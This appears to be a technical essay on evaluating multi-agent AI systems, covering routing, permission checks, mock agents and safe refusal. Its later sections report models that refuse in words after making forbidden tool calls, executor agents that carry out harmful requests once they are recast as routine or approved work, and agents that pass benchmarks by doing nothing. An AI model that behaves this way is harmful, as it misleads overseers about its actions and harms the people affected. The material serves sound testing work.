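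In Anthropic's example, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem. The model failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's view, found a better solution for the customer. If the policy was badly worded, the airline may consider using the loophole a breach, yet a test that looks only at the customer's result would reward it.

I think a test should enforce the order of steps only where it matters. An approval has to come before a payment because its purpose is to prevent bad payments. But suppose a procedure also posts a message in Slack and updates a record in Salesforce, and either can come first. A test that requires an exact sequence would fail a run that did these two steps in the reverse of the listed order. A contract can require approval before payment and leave the order of the other two steps open.

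Averaging the checks can also rank a run that breaks a rule above one that follows the procedure. Suppose a run makes a payment before getting approval but does everything else correctly. It fails the checks on tool order and tool execution, so its trace score is 0.6. Its final state is correct, so its orchestration score is 0.8. Another run follows the procedure but makes one extra, harmless lookup. That lookup can make the run fail every trace check except the one on arguments, for a trace score of 0.2 and an orchestration score of 0.6. With contracts, the first run fails because of the early payment, and the second passes despite the extra lookup.

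Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent includes something close to contracts. It requires calls that verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most 100 and send a confirmation, and it separately checks that the refund went through. The sample includes many kinds of check for illustration, and Anthropic does not suggest using them all every time. If the test checks only that each call occurred, it would pass an agent that paid the refund before verifying the customer. Requiring verification before the refund would fix this without prescribing the rest of the path.

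Tests also need to check the final state, since neither the contracts nor a comparison of tool names would catch the wrong-seat run. An agent can also claim success when nothing has happened, so Anthropic distinguishes a message that a flight is booked from a reservation in the database. But when the correct outcome is to change nothing, an agent that does no work passes a check on side effects. Tests of results can also be too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the research benchmark CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed such problems and gave the model a less restrictive supporting program, the score rose to 95%.

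### Where the contracts come from

Some contracts are already in the code. Kahani and Bagherzadeh load the airline program and extract its agents, tools, permissions and handoffs automatically. This saves work, but it can copy a programmer's mistake into the test. If someone mistakenly gives triage the seat-update tool, permissions extracted after that change will allow it, and the run in which triage uses the forbidden tool will pass. The tester needs a source that doesn't change with the code, such as an approved earlier version of the permissions or the company's written policy.

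A written policy has to be translated into rules that a program can check. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) does this for an assistant that controls a car's windows, climate and navigation. The system checks the assistant's planned actions at runtime, but a tester could apply the same kind of rule to a recorded trace.

A language model first splits the policy into single rules. Each rule gets a type, such as a prohibition or a required confirmation, and a list of the tools that trigger it. The model then tries to write rules that depend on the car's state in an executable form:

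$$e_r = \langle g,\ \varphi,\ \lhd,\ v,\ \omega \rangle.$$

Here $g$ is the tool that reads the relevant state, $\varphi$ selects the values to examine, $\lhd$ is a comparison such as "greater than", $v$ is a threshold, and $\omega$ is the action the policy requires if the comparison is true.

Under one policy sentence, the assistant must close all windows that are more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. In the executable rule, $g$ reads the window positions, $\varphi$ selects each window's position, $\lhd$ is "greater than", $v$ is 20, and $\omega$ closes that window. Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are at 0% and 10%. If the assistant plans only to turn on the air conditioning, the program calculates that the assistant must also close the two front windows.

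The program also accounts for the planned actions. If the assistant plans to open every window to 50% and turn on the air conditioning, the program predicts the resulting positions and requires the assistant to close all four windows. A check based only on the current positions would miss the two rear windows.

If the program can't confirm that an action required by a rule has valid arguments, it drops the rule's executable form and the rule becomes advisory. A second language model then decides whether a possible breach of that rule is real, so the result again depends on a model's judgement.

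An executable rule can also be wrong. Validation checks that the car's tools will accept a command, but not that the rule matches the policy. If the model wrote 30 instead of 20, the rule would still run, and the program would always enforce the wrong limit. Bouchekir and colleagues store the compiled rules and reuse them whenever the same policy appears, so one misreading could affect many conversations. Somebody who knows the policy should compare each rule with the original sentence before anyone relies on it.

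Other parts of a policy are hard to turn into code. A program can check that the assistant asked the driver a question and got a "yes", but not whether an ambiguous request, such as "open the window", needed a question. The program also reports no violations when no rule covers a task, so a clean report may only mean that the rules have a gap.

The results fit this pattern, although they come from only 30 tasks with three attempts each. The system succeeded on all three attempts for 70% of the tasks about unavailable features or missing information, where code can look up the relevant facts. It did so for 50% of the ordinary policy tasks and 40% of the ambiguous requests. Overall, it scored 53.3%, one task more than the competition organisers' baseline at 50.0%. The comparison covers the whole system, so it does not measure how much the compiled rules contributed.

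### Testing the orchestrator with mock agents

Contracts can identify the step where a run went wrong, but a task failure may still have several causes. If a passenger doesn't get her seat, the orchestrator may have left out her confirmation number, or the seat-booking agent may have ignored it. A tester can distinguish these causes by replacing the seat-booking agent with a mock agent that returns a prepared response. The mock confirms seat 7A only if the handoff contains the confirmation number K4T9QX and the requested seat. If the handoff is complete and the mock works properly, a later failure must come from somewhere else, such as how the orchestrator used the response.

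*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) describes a test with 200 mock agents built at the software company SAP. The agents represent business functions such as finance, procurement and customer support. The test has 208 scenarios with 1,051 expected agent calls. The orchestrator receives only the request and has to work out which agents to call, in what order and with what information.

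Each mock is a language model with a prepared answer and two lists for the scenario. One list contains details that identify the subject, such as an order number or a piece of equipment. The other contains keywords for the information that the mock can provide. The mock places each request in one of three categories:

- **Match:** the request identifies the subject, and the mock has all the information requested. It returns the prepared answer.
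- **Close match:** the request identifies the subject, but the mock has only some of the information. It returns that part.
- **Mismatch:** the request does not identify the subject, falls outside the mock's job or meets a condition for refusal. The mock asks for more detail or declines.

The order of calls therefore matters. If an orchestrator needs a supplier's name from one agent before it can question another, it can't skip the first call. In one scenario, a company wants to launch a new thermal paste, and the orchestrator has to call six agents in sequence, for tasks ranging from developing the recipe to checking the mixing equipment.

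To score the choice of agents, Dhanyamraju and colleagues compare the set of agents that the orchestrator called, $A$, with the expected set, $E$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap E|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap E|}{|E|}.$$

Precision falls when the orchestrator calls unnecessary agents, and recall falls when it misses necessary ones. If it should call four agents and calls three of them plus one unnecessary agent, both scores are 0.75.

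Because these are sets, repeated calls to the same agent count once, so precision and recall can miss failures in scenarios that test recovery. In one scenario, an equipment agent is designed to leave a failure forecast out of its first answer, and the orchestrator should notice and ask again. An orchestrator that never asks again still has perfect precision and recall, because it called the only expected agent. To catch this failure, the tester needs a contract requiring the second call, or a check that the final answer includes the forecast. The SAP researchers score the completeness of the final answer separately.

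The experiment compared two orchestrators, one that plans its agent calls in advance and one that chooses them as it goes. On simple requests, the average completeness of the first orchestrator's answers was 91% when fewer than ten agents were available and 36% when there were 200. For the second, it was 96% and 54%. The mocks had the necessary information ready, so missing business data does not explain the low scores. The larger choice of agents may explain them, but the scenarios also differed, so the experiment doesn't establish that.

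Mock agents can introduce errors. Dhanyamraju and colleagues call their mocks deterministic, but each one uses a language model to classify the request, so a mock could mistake a complete request for an incomplete one and the tester would wrongly blame the orchestrator. A tester can reduce this risk by using ordinary code to check for exact identifiers such as K4T9QX and by reading a sample of the mocks' decisions.

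The completeness score measures how much of the expected answer appears in the final reply but does not penalise invented or contradictory additions. An orchestrator could report the correct supplier and make up a delivery date without losing points.

The mocks have instructions never to invent data, and they usually respond faster than real agents. A real seat-booking agent might confirm seat 7A after changing a different booking, or take so long that triage resends the request. So testers also need to run the orchestrator with the real agents and a test copy of the booking database, and check the same contracts and the final seat assignments.

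## Routing correctness: the right destination, the right object and permission to proceed

The SAP test scored orchestrators on whether they called the right agents, but a request can reach the right agent and still go wrong. Suppose a passenger holds two bookings, one for herself and one for her father, and writes, "Please move Dad to 7A." The seat-booking agent is the right destination. But if the orchestrator passes it her confirmation number instead of her father's, the agent will change the wrong booking. And if check-in for her father's flight has closed, no agent should change his seat.

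*Route Before Response* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) defines a route by three fields. The action is the service the request needs, such as a seat change. The object is the registered item the service will act on, such as the father's booking. The outcome is either dispatch, which sends the request to the service, or one of four ways to stop it: ask for clarification, defer, hand off or reject.

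If a request should go ahead, the route is correct only if the system dispatches it with the right action and object. If it should stop, the system has to stop it in the right way. The action then doesn't affect the score, because no service receives the request.

Researchers have usually studied these questions separately. According to *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026), most work on routing focuses on where to send a query, while most work on guardrails focuses on whether the query is safe. A router can choose the right destination but misjudge whether the query is safe, partly because the message often doesn't contain the information needed to tell. For example, "Please move Dad to 7A" doesn't show whether check-in is still open.

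### False dispatch and false block

A false dispatch sends a request to a service when the request should have stopped. A false block stops a request that should have gone ahead. Each rate has its own denominator:

$$\text{false dispatch rate} = \frac{\text{requests that should have stopped but went ahead}}{\text{all requests that should have stopped}}$$

$$\text{false block rate} = \frac{\text{requests that should have gone ahead but stopped}}{\text{all requests that should have gone ahead}}$$

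Suppose 90 of 100 requests should go ahead and ten should stop. A router that dispatches everything is right about whether to proceed 90% of the time, but its false dispatch rate is 100%. Stopping everything would reduce that rate to zero, but the router would be useless. Testers therefore need to measure both how often the router makes this choice correctly and how often it dispatches requests that should stop.

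They also need to check the complete route, because triage can correctly let a request proceed but send it to the wrong agent. Sending a seat change to the FAQ agent, for example, is neither a false dispatch nor a false block.

The two errors rarely do equal harm. A false dispatch can move money or change a stranger's booking, whereas a false block often means only that a customer has to try again or call. But a false block can do harm too, for instance by stopping somebody from freezing a stolen bank card.

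### How RouteBR chooses a route

Cao and colleagues built RouteBR, a program that routes customer requests at a financial institution to five actions: advice, information lookup, account analysis, support and protected operations. Protected operations require a verified identity and permission. The objects of these requests are mostly exchange-traded funds.

Suppose a customer writes, "Sell my shares in the gold fund," and the institution treats sales as protected operations. RouteBR would handle the message as follows.

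1. A language model reads the message, the recent conversation, the list of services and the list of registered funds. It proposes one action and one object, here a protected operation on the gold fund. It may also list up to two alternative actions.
2. Code checks that the action and the object are on the lists and fit together. If they fail this check, the model gets one chance to correct the format of its answer, but not to change its choice. A second failure stops the request.
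3. Code reads the facts of the current situation, such as whether the customer has permission, and goes through a list of rules in order of priority. The first rule that matches sets the outcome.
4. If that rule allows the request but the model could not tell which fund the customer meant, the outcome is a request for clarification.
5. If the rule allows the request and the object is valid, the code dispatches it.

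With $a$ for the action, $o$ for the object and $b$ for the outcome of the first matching rule, the last three steps are

$$\text{result} = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } b \neq \text{allow} \\ \text{clarify} & \text{if } b = \text{allow and } o \text{ is unresolved} \\ \text{dispatch}(a, o) & \text{if } b = \text{allow and } o \text{ is valid for } a. \end{cases}$$

Cao and colleagues withheld the rules and the customer's permission from the model so that it would choose the action the customer asked for, not the one most likely to be allowed.

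For the same reason, a lower-ranked action can never replace a blocked first choice. Suppose the model ranks the sale first and investment advice second, and the customer has no permission to sell. RouteBR stops the request. If it moved on to the next action, the customer would get advice she hadn't asked for, and the trace would show a successful dispatch where a rule had blocked the request. RouteBR keeps the alternatives in the record, where engineers can use them to find ambiguous service descriptions. Stopping the request also withholds advice that some customers would welcome. An institution that wants to offer it could write an explicit rule, which testers could then check.

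Other researchers place a similar check just before each tool call. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines a function that contains no model and returns allow, deny or escalate. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that checking the reservation records prevented a meaningful share of silent failures in simulated airline tasks.

### What the 200-case test found

To test RouteBR, Cao and colleagues wrote 600 scenarios based on recurring patterns in a real institution's confidential requests. Three of the institution's engineers reviewed the scenarios and the expected routes together. The researchers used 120 scenarios for development and 160 to compare models, which left 320 for the final tests. The main test uses 200 of these, including 126 in which the request should stop.

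RouteBR was compared with two simpler systems, in which a single model call chooses the whole route. One system's prompt included the same rules that RouteBR's code applies and the same facts about the situation. The other system had no rules. All three used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table also includes 80 paired cases, described below.

| Measure | RouteBR | One call with rules | One call without rules |
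|---|---|---|---|
| Complete route correct (200 main cases) | 97.5% | 95.5% | 41.0% |
| Both cases in a pair correct (40 pairs) | 37 | 40 | 4 |
| False dispatches (166 cases that should stop) | 0 | 1 | 127 |
| False blocks (114 cases that should go ahead) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The system without rules chose the right action in 94.0% of the main cases, so it would have passed a test that checked only the destination. But it dispatched 96 of the 126 main-test requests that it should have stopped. Its score of 41.0% is only four percentage points higher than the 37% a router would get if it chose every action and object correctly but never stopped a request.

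RouteBR was hardly better at choosing the action. It chose the wrong one in ten of 200 cases, for an accuracy of 95.0%. Five of these errors produced wrong routes, and four of those confused account analysis with information lookup. In the other five cases, the request stopped correctly anyway, which hid the error. Hidden errors matter because a customer who later gets permission could be sent to the wrong service, so testers should record the proposed action even when the request stops.

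RouteBR chose slightly more correct routes than the one-call system with rules, 195 against 191. RouteBR alone was right in seven cases, and the other system alone was right in three. A statistical test on these ten cases gave a p-value of 0.344, meaning that if the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time.

Most of the improvement over 41.0% came from adding the rules, and a model that had them in its prompt followed them well. The experiment therefore doesn't show that moving the rules from the prompt into code makes routing more accurate.

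The case for enforcing rules in code rests on control and record-keeping. Whatever the model writes, RouteBR cannot dispatch an action that the matching rule forbids, and an auditor can replay the decision without calling the model again. On the 160 cases used to compare models, RouteBR made no false dispatches with any of the six models tested, while its false block rate ranged from 0% to 6.6% depending on the model. A customer might also persuade a model to ignore a rule in its prompt, which she could not do with code. The benchmark varied services, references to funds and account conditions, so it is weak evidence of how either design would handle deliberate manipulation.

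Code can only apply the rules to the facts and the action it receives. In the benchmark, those facts include whether a request is unsupported or unclear in scope. A live system would need a person or another model to judge that from the message, and the published error rates don't include mistakes at this step. If the model labels a sale as an information lookup, the code applies the rules for lookups. The customer's shares are then safe only if the lookup service can't sell them.

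The scenarios also come from one institution and use invented rules and account conditions. The engineers did not label them independently, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed. Each system handled each main case once. The results show that the design works on these cases, but not how often it would fail with real customers.

### Changing one fact at a time

The 80 paired cases test whether a router responds to facts outside the message. Both cases in a pair have the same message, conversation, services and fund, but one fact about the situation differs, such as whether the customer has permission. Exactly one of the two requests should go ahead, and a system passes only if it gets both right.

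Scoring by pairs exposes routers that ignore the changed fact. A router that always dispatches to the right service, or one that always stops, gets half the individual cases right but none of the pairs.

The one-call system with rules passed all 40 pairs without code enforcement, while RouteBR passed 37 with it. In each of the three failed pairs, RouteBR stopped the request that had to stop, but its model confused account analysis with information lookup and sent the other request to the wrong service.

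Cao and colleagues then removed only RouteBR's rule check. Without it, RouteBR passed none of the 40 pairs and dispatched all 40 requests it should have stopped. This follows from the design, because nothing else in the program responds to the changed fact. The result confirms that RouteBR has no second safeguard for these requests, but it doesn't show whether code is a better safeguard than a prompt.

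Another 40 cases tested how RouteBR handled objects, with funds identified by code, by name or by vague references such as "it". RouteBR got all 40 routes right. When the researchers disabled the part that identifies the fund, RouteBR still had no false dispatches, but it blocked all 22 requests that should have gone ahead because it couldn't resolve any fund. A tester who measured only false dispatches would have missed this failure.

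An airline could build the same kind of test by running the request "Please move Dad to 7A" once with check-in open and once with it closed. The two runs have different expected results, regardless of how the agents phrase their replies. A second pair of runs could keep check-in open and change only whether the passenger has authority over her father's booking.

### Keyword rules, text matching and model routers

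RouteBR uses a language model to choose the action, but developers often use cheaper methods, such as keyword rules. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 26 tasks. Each method chose among four ways to handle a task (call a tool, run code, divide the task into parts or reason without tools) rather than among named agents.

Each task had a written description and some surface flags, simple markers that a rule can match. In 16 ordinary tasks, the flags agreed with the description. In the other ten, the description was clear but the flags were missing or misleading. For example, a task might carry a flag for code even though its description asks only for an explanation.

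| Router | 16 ordinary tasks | 10 misleading tasks | All 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same route every time | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Keyword and flag rules | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| Text matcher | 88% | 100% | 92% |
| Language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The text matcher compares the words of the description with a sample text for each route and gives more weight to distinctive words. It uses no language model or training, yet it routed every misleading task correctly. The keyword rules therefore failed because they relied on the flags, not because the tasks were hard. They did worse on the misleading tasks than always choosing the same route.

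Ten tasks are very few, so Chen and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals. For a router with no correct answers in $n$ tasks, the upper end of the interval they use, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

With $n = 10$, this is 0.28. The keyword rules' true accuracy on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to 28%, and the model's anywhere from 72% to 100%. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real. But by the same method, the model's true accuracy across all 26 tasks could plausibly be as low as 87%, despite its perfect score. The model got every task right in all three passes, which shows that its choices were stable, but the 78 correct answers come from only 26 tasks, so the sample size is still 26.

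The researchers wrote the expected answers themselves and designed the misleading tasks to defeat rules that match flags. The 0% score shows what happens when the flags are wrong, but not how often they are wrong in practice. That frequency affects the choice of router, because if the table's percentages held in general, keyword rules would beat the text matcher whenever fewer than about one task in nine was misleading. The four routes also don't include stopping, so the experiment can't measure false dispatches.

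*Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger benchmark that does include requests a router should reject. The router has to send questions to law, finance or healthcare and reject everything else, including unsafe text and questions in other languages. A small text classifier offered the best balance of accuracy and speed; it was 88% accurate and took less than four milliseconds. A developer should probably try a method like this before paying for a language model to route every message.

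Keyword rules can also cause problems when a language model backs them up. Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, tested routing in an IBM system for engineers who monitor computer networks and software. Of 351 requests, 289 required matching data fields from different products, 30 required a database query, 29 a chart and three a reduction in stored monitoring data.

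The language model alone routed 94.3% of the requests correctly. But a router that sent everything to the field-matching agent would have scored 82%, because most requests belong there. To expose this, Siddharth and colleagues also calculated an F1 score for each agent. F1 combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

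An agent's precision is the share of requests sent to it that belonged there, and its recall is the share of requests belonging to it that reached it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all agents, so it gives a rare request type as much weight as a common one. The router that always picks field matching has an F1 of 0.90 for that agent and zero for the other three, so its macro-F1 is only 0.23. The language model's macro-F1 was 0.827.

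IBM's deployed version tries keyword rules first and calls the model only if no rule matches. Many requests for database queries begin with phrases such as "Show me", which the rules associate with charts. The rules sent some of these requests to the chart agent, so the combined router did slightly worse than the model alone. Overall accuracy barely changed because few requests needed a database query.

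### Requests that need several agents

A passenger who asks for a new seat and the baggage allowance needs two agents. A tester can score the orchestrator's choice of agents with precision and recall, as in the SAP test. Exact set match is stricter because it counts a request as correct only if the orchestrator called every expected agent and no others.

Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation* (2025) includes a small example.

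| Query | Expected | Called | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | billing, search | search, billing | exact match |
| 2 | FAQ | FAQ | exact match |
| 3 | unknown | file upload | wrong |
| 4 | FAQ, billing | FAQ | billing missed |

Two of the four queries match exactly. Query 4 is a partial match, and the customer would get an answer to half of her question. Microsoft's scoring program can leave out queries labelled "unknown" or "out of scope". Without query 3, the exact match rate rises from 50% to 67%. But if "unknown" means that no agent should handle the query, leaving out query 3 removes the only false dispatch in the data. A tester who uses this option needs to score the excluded queries separately.

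Microsoft scores the later stages, such as finding documents and writing the answer, only for queries that reached the right agents, so engineers don't blame the answering agent for a routing mistake. But this means the later scores don't describe what the average customer receives.

*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026) applied these measures to a Korean system that explains health check results. In one query, a user might ask how their blood pressure is changing, whether the trend is worrying and what to change in daily life. A model identifies up to four needs in the query, and a fixed table assigns an agent to each need. The 120 test queries needed 277 agent calls in total.

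The system called exactly the right set of agents for 113 queries, or 94.2%. Its precision was 0.979 and its recall 0.989, which correspond to about 280 calls, six of them unnecessary, and three missed calls. The researchers also tested a version that could call only one agent per query. It matched the expected set once, the most it could have, because only one query needed a single agent. The comparison shows that one agent can't cover several needs, but it is weak evidence of the router's quality.

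Good routing did not make the answers much safer. A model grading the answers flagged at least one critical failure in 13.3% of those from the full system and 15.0% of those from the single-agent version. The full system invented fewer numbers but more often misjudged whether a result was normal or the direction of a trend. Kim and colleagues say their routing scores do not measure answer quality.

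The test was also easier than real use because none of the 120 queries belonged to the system's categories for requests it should refuse. Every query had a correct agent, so a false dispatch was impossible. The health records were synthetic, each query ran once, and the researchers work for the company that developed the system.

An orchestrator can also choose the right agents and then fail to call them. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for seven warning signs of a dangerous headache, with one agent for each sign. The orchestrator reads a description of the patient and lists the agents that should examine the case. In practice, it sometimes failed to call all of them, especially with small models. Wu and colleagues added ordinary code that compares the list with the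 answers received and runs any missing agent.

This repair works only if the list is right. If the orchestrator leaves the agent for sudden, severe headaches off its list, comparing the calls with that list won't reveal the omission. A tester should check the list against the expert's labels and, separately, check the calls against the list. Wu and colleagues do not report how often calls went missing. Their best F1 score, 0.605, measures how well the whole system identified the warning signs, and they consider it too low for clinical use.

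Recall must be interpreted carefully when agents can substitute for one another. The health-check system needed every agent on the expected list, but a request to "email the team about Monday's deadline" may need only one of several email tools. Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, studied an office assistant with 110 agents and 584 tools, many of which overlapped. They counted every suitable tool as a correct answer. With all the tools available, an average query had 3.2 suitable ones, so a router that picked one suitable tool would typically have a recall below one third.

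With GPT-5.4, F1 on requests that did not name a tool fell from 58.2% with ten agents to 42.1% with all 110. F1 fell partly because the number of suitable tools grew, but precision also fell, from 68% to 60%, meaning that a larger share of the router's choices were wrong. The SAP experiment couldn't separate the effect of more agents from that of different requests, but Gillespie and Perry followed the same 731 requests at every size, and F1 still fell by 14.9 percentage points. With all 584 tools, 69% of requests still reached at least one suitable tool, which is a more useful measure than F1 for a task that needs only one.

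Most of their requests came from a language model, but they also tested 1,435 written by real users, for which three linguists labelled the suitable tools. GPT-5.4's F1 on these was 27.9% with all the tools. The real requests contained misspellings, fragments and unclear aims that the generated ones lacked. The linguists may also have been stricter about which tools were suitable, which could explain part of the difference. RouteBR, OrchestraBench and the health-check study all used requests written for the test, so their routing scores may also be higher than they would be on real traffic.

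## Safe refusal: stopping for the right reason at the right point

A run can end badly even when the router correctly stops a request. Suppose a stranger asks the airline help desk to move another passenger out of seat 7A, and the system replies, "I'm sorry, I can't change that booking." This reply is correct, but a tester who reads only the reply can't tell whether an agent had already changed the seat. The tester also can't tell whether the system refused because the caller had no authority or because it couldn't reach the database.

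### Three conditions for a safe refusal

A refusal is safe if it meets three conditions:

1. No step of the run, before or after the refusal, has a forbidden side effect.
2. The run ends in a way that suits the request.
3. The trace records why the run stopped.

The suitable endings are RouteBR's four alternatives to dispatch. The system should ask for clarification if the user can supply what is missing, such as which of two bookings she means. It should defer if the request could go ahead later, for example once the reservation database is working again. It should hand the request to a person if the decision needs authority or judgement that the agents lack. It should reject the request if nobody is allowed to carry it out.

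The recorded reason matters because a system can stop the right request by accident. Suppose the seat-booking agent turns the stranger away only because he typed a space in the middle of the confirmation number. The booking is unchanged, but he will succeed as soon as he types the number correctly. A tester can detect this by removing only the space and checking whether the run still stops, as it should. The name of the rule that code applied is better evidence than a model's explanation, which may be plausible but have had no part in the decision.

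Here are five ways the stranger's request could end.

| What happens | Booking unchanged? | Suitable ending? | Reason recorded? | Safe refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system rejects the request before any tool call | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent changes the seat, then politely refuses | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A tool crashes before the change | Yes | No | Only an error code | No |
| The run hits its time limit after the change | No | No | Only the time limit | No |
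| The system never replies | Yes | No | No | No |

The crash and the silence leave the booking unchanged, but the airline doesn't learn that somebody tried to change it. They also cause trouble for honest customers. Someone who gets no reply to a payment request doesn't know whether the payment went through, and may pay twice by trying again.

### Refusing in words while acting

A model can call a forbidden tool and then write a refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how this happens in six models with mock tools from six regulated fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. For a run $x$, let $F(x)$ be the set of forbidden tool calls that the model attempted. The run counts as a gap between words and actions if

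$$\mathrm{GAP}(x) = \text{safe text}(x) \wedge F(x) \neq \varnothing.$$

The text is safe if the final reply refuses the request and contains none of the personal data that the researchers planted in the tools' results. Every model sometimes produced safe text but also made a forbidden tool call. This happened in 219 runs even when the instructions told the models to check authorisation before calling a tool.

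This measure counts attempts, including those that code would have blocked. A run with a blocked attempt can therefore still be a safe refusal, although the tester should report the attempt. A gap rate of zero does not by itself show that a model refuses safely, because a model that never refuses can't produce a gap.

Testers need to score what a system says and what it does in the same run. If a system refuses in 60% of runs and does harm in 40%, it could be doing both in anywhere from zero to 40% of runs. Cartagena and Teixeira note that AgentHarm, an earlier benchmark, reports refusals and completed harm as separate scores, even though its creators saw models refuse after several tools had run. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found the same pattern in open-weight models, which declined requests in words after issuing the call to retrieve information.

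Testing refusals in a separate chat is no substitute for testing them with tools available. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) sent matched versions of each harmful request to five open-weight models, with and without tools. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available. The tool versions also named particular tools, so the difference in wording may explain some of the change.

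Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls partly because it made few tool calls, not because it chose its actions more carefully. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B.

### Timeouts and silence in test results

An agent that can't complete a task should also stop and give a reason. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) compared five versions of an agent built on ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between writing a thought and calling a tool. Two versions had no checks outside the model. The other three had checks written in ordinary code, and one of those three also used model calls as judges. The agents answered factual questions that required four linked lookups.

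None of the 20 unchecked runs ended in a refusal. Ten had a 12-step limit, and all ten reached it without an answer. Afoud and Wu removed the limit for the other ten, and the agents called the same tool repeatedly until the model provider's token limit ended the run. The version with code checks and no planner gave the correct answer in eight of ten runs and abstained in the other two, with a recorded cause.

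The results table nevertheless lists ten abstentions for the unchecked versions. Afoud and Wu explain that the test program recorded an abstention whenever the step limit ended a run without an answer, so these were timeouts rather than refusals.

This was a pilot with 47 runs, five questions and one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The best-performing version gave identical results on repeated runs, so its ten runs amount to only five distinct ones. The checked versions had a safeguard against repeating the same tool call, which alone may have prevented the endless loops. In informal trials, larger models stopped without checks, but on harder questions they sometimes gave fluent answers that the evidence did not support. The study concerns agents that cannot finish a task. Its questions were harmless, so it doesn't show how agents handle requests they should reject.

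Benchmarks can also reward an agent for doing nothing, since an unchanged database is the correct result when the agent should refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. On 50 of the benchmark's airline tasks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded scores of 30% for an agent built on GPT-5 and 44% for one built on Claude Opus 4, so the do-nothing agent would apparently have outscored the GPT-5 agent.

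Other scoring methods overlook the reason for an ending or its type. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) uses airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and scores the final database and the facts given to the customer. A model also judges whether the agent followed the airline's policy, but that judgement doesn't count toward the score. *UniACE* (2026) instructs a model grading τ-bench conversations to treat a transfer to a person as a rejection, which merges two of the four endings. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) is closer to what a test of safe refusal needs, because it audits an agent's actions separately from its statements about the policy.

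### When one agent refuses and another carries on

In a multi-agent system, a refusal by one agent doesn't necessarily end the run. A planning agent may write that it can't help, and the program may then pass that message to the next agent as if it were a plan.

In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of agents in which a planner turns a request into steps and an executor is supposed to carry them out. They wrote 30 harmful scenarios, including data theft, fraud and sabotage. Each has an explicit version and a version recast as routine work. For example, a fraudulent transfer might become a payment to a supplier.

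The experiment's five conditions differ in the wording of the request, whether a planner handles it first, and whether the executor's instructions describe the task as already approved. The table shows how often each executor complied.

| What the executor receives | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
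| Routine-sounding request | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Planner's output for the routine-sounding request | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| Planner's output for the explicit request, described as approved | 31.1% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Planner's output for the routine-sounding request, described as approved | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the planner for the other three models, and GPT-4o mini was the planner for Claude. Each figure comes from 90 outputs. The executors had no tools, so an executor counted as complying if its text carried out the request or gave detailed instructions for it.

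For GPT-4o mini, the first and last rows are identical because the changes between them cancel out. The routine wording raised compliance by 21 percentage points, the planner's involvement lowered it by 23, and the approval message then raised it by two. A tester who compared only the first and last rows would wrongly conclude that the planner and the new wording made no difference.

The model families also reacted differently. Gemini was the safest model when it received the explicit request directly, but its compliance rose from 8.9% to 38.9% in the last condition. When Gemini was both planner and executor, compliance was 75.6%. Claude complied less often in the last condition than with the explicit request. Testing the executor alone can therefore rank the models' safety incorrectly, so a developer has to test the pair of models that will run together.

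With only 30 scenarios, none of the separate effects of wording, planning or approval remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Liu and colleagues then combined these scenarios with 84 others adapted from existing benchmarks. Across all 114, routine wording raised compliance by 16 points for GPT and Gemini and by 24 for DeepSeek, but barely changed it for Claude.

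The exact rates are uncertain because a model judged the outputs. Two other models judged fewer outputs compliant, and when one of them judged a smaller sample, the effect of routine wording on GPT disappeared.

Some cases of compliance may also not have been failures to refuse. No independent reviewers confirmed that each routine-sounding version still asked for the harmful act. An agent that reads a request to pay an invoice can't tell from the wording whether the invoice is genuine, just as "Please move Dad to 7A" doesn't show whether check-in is open. Refusing everything that resembles a disguised fraud would also stop real payments, so the agent needs to look up the invoice.

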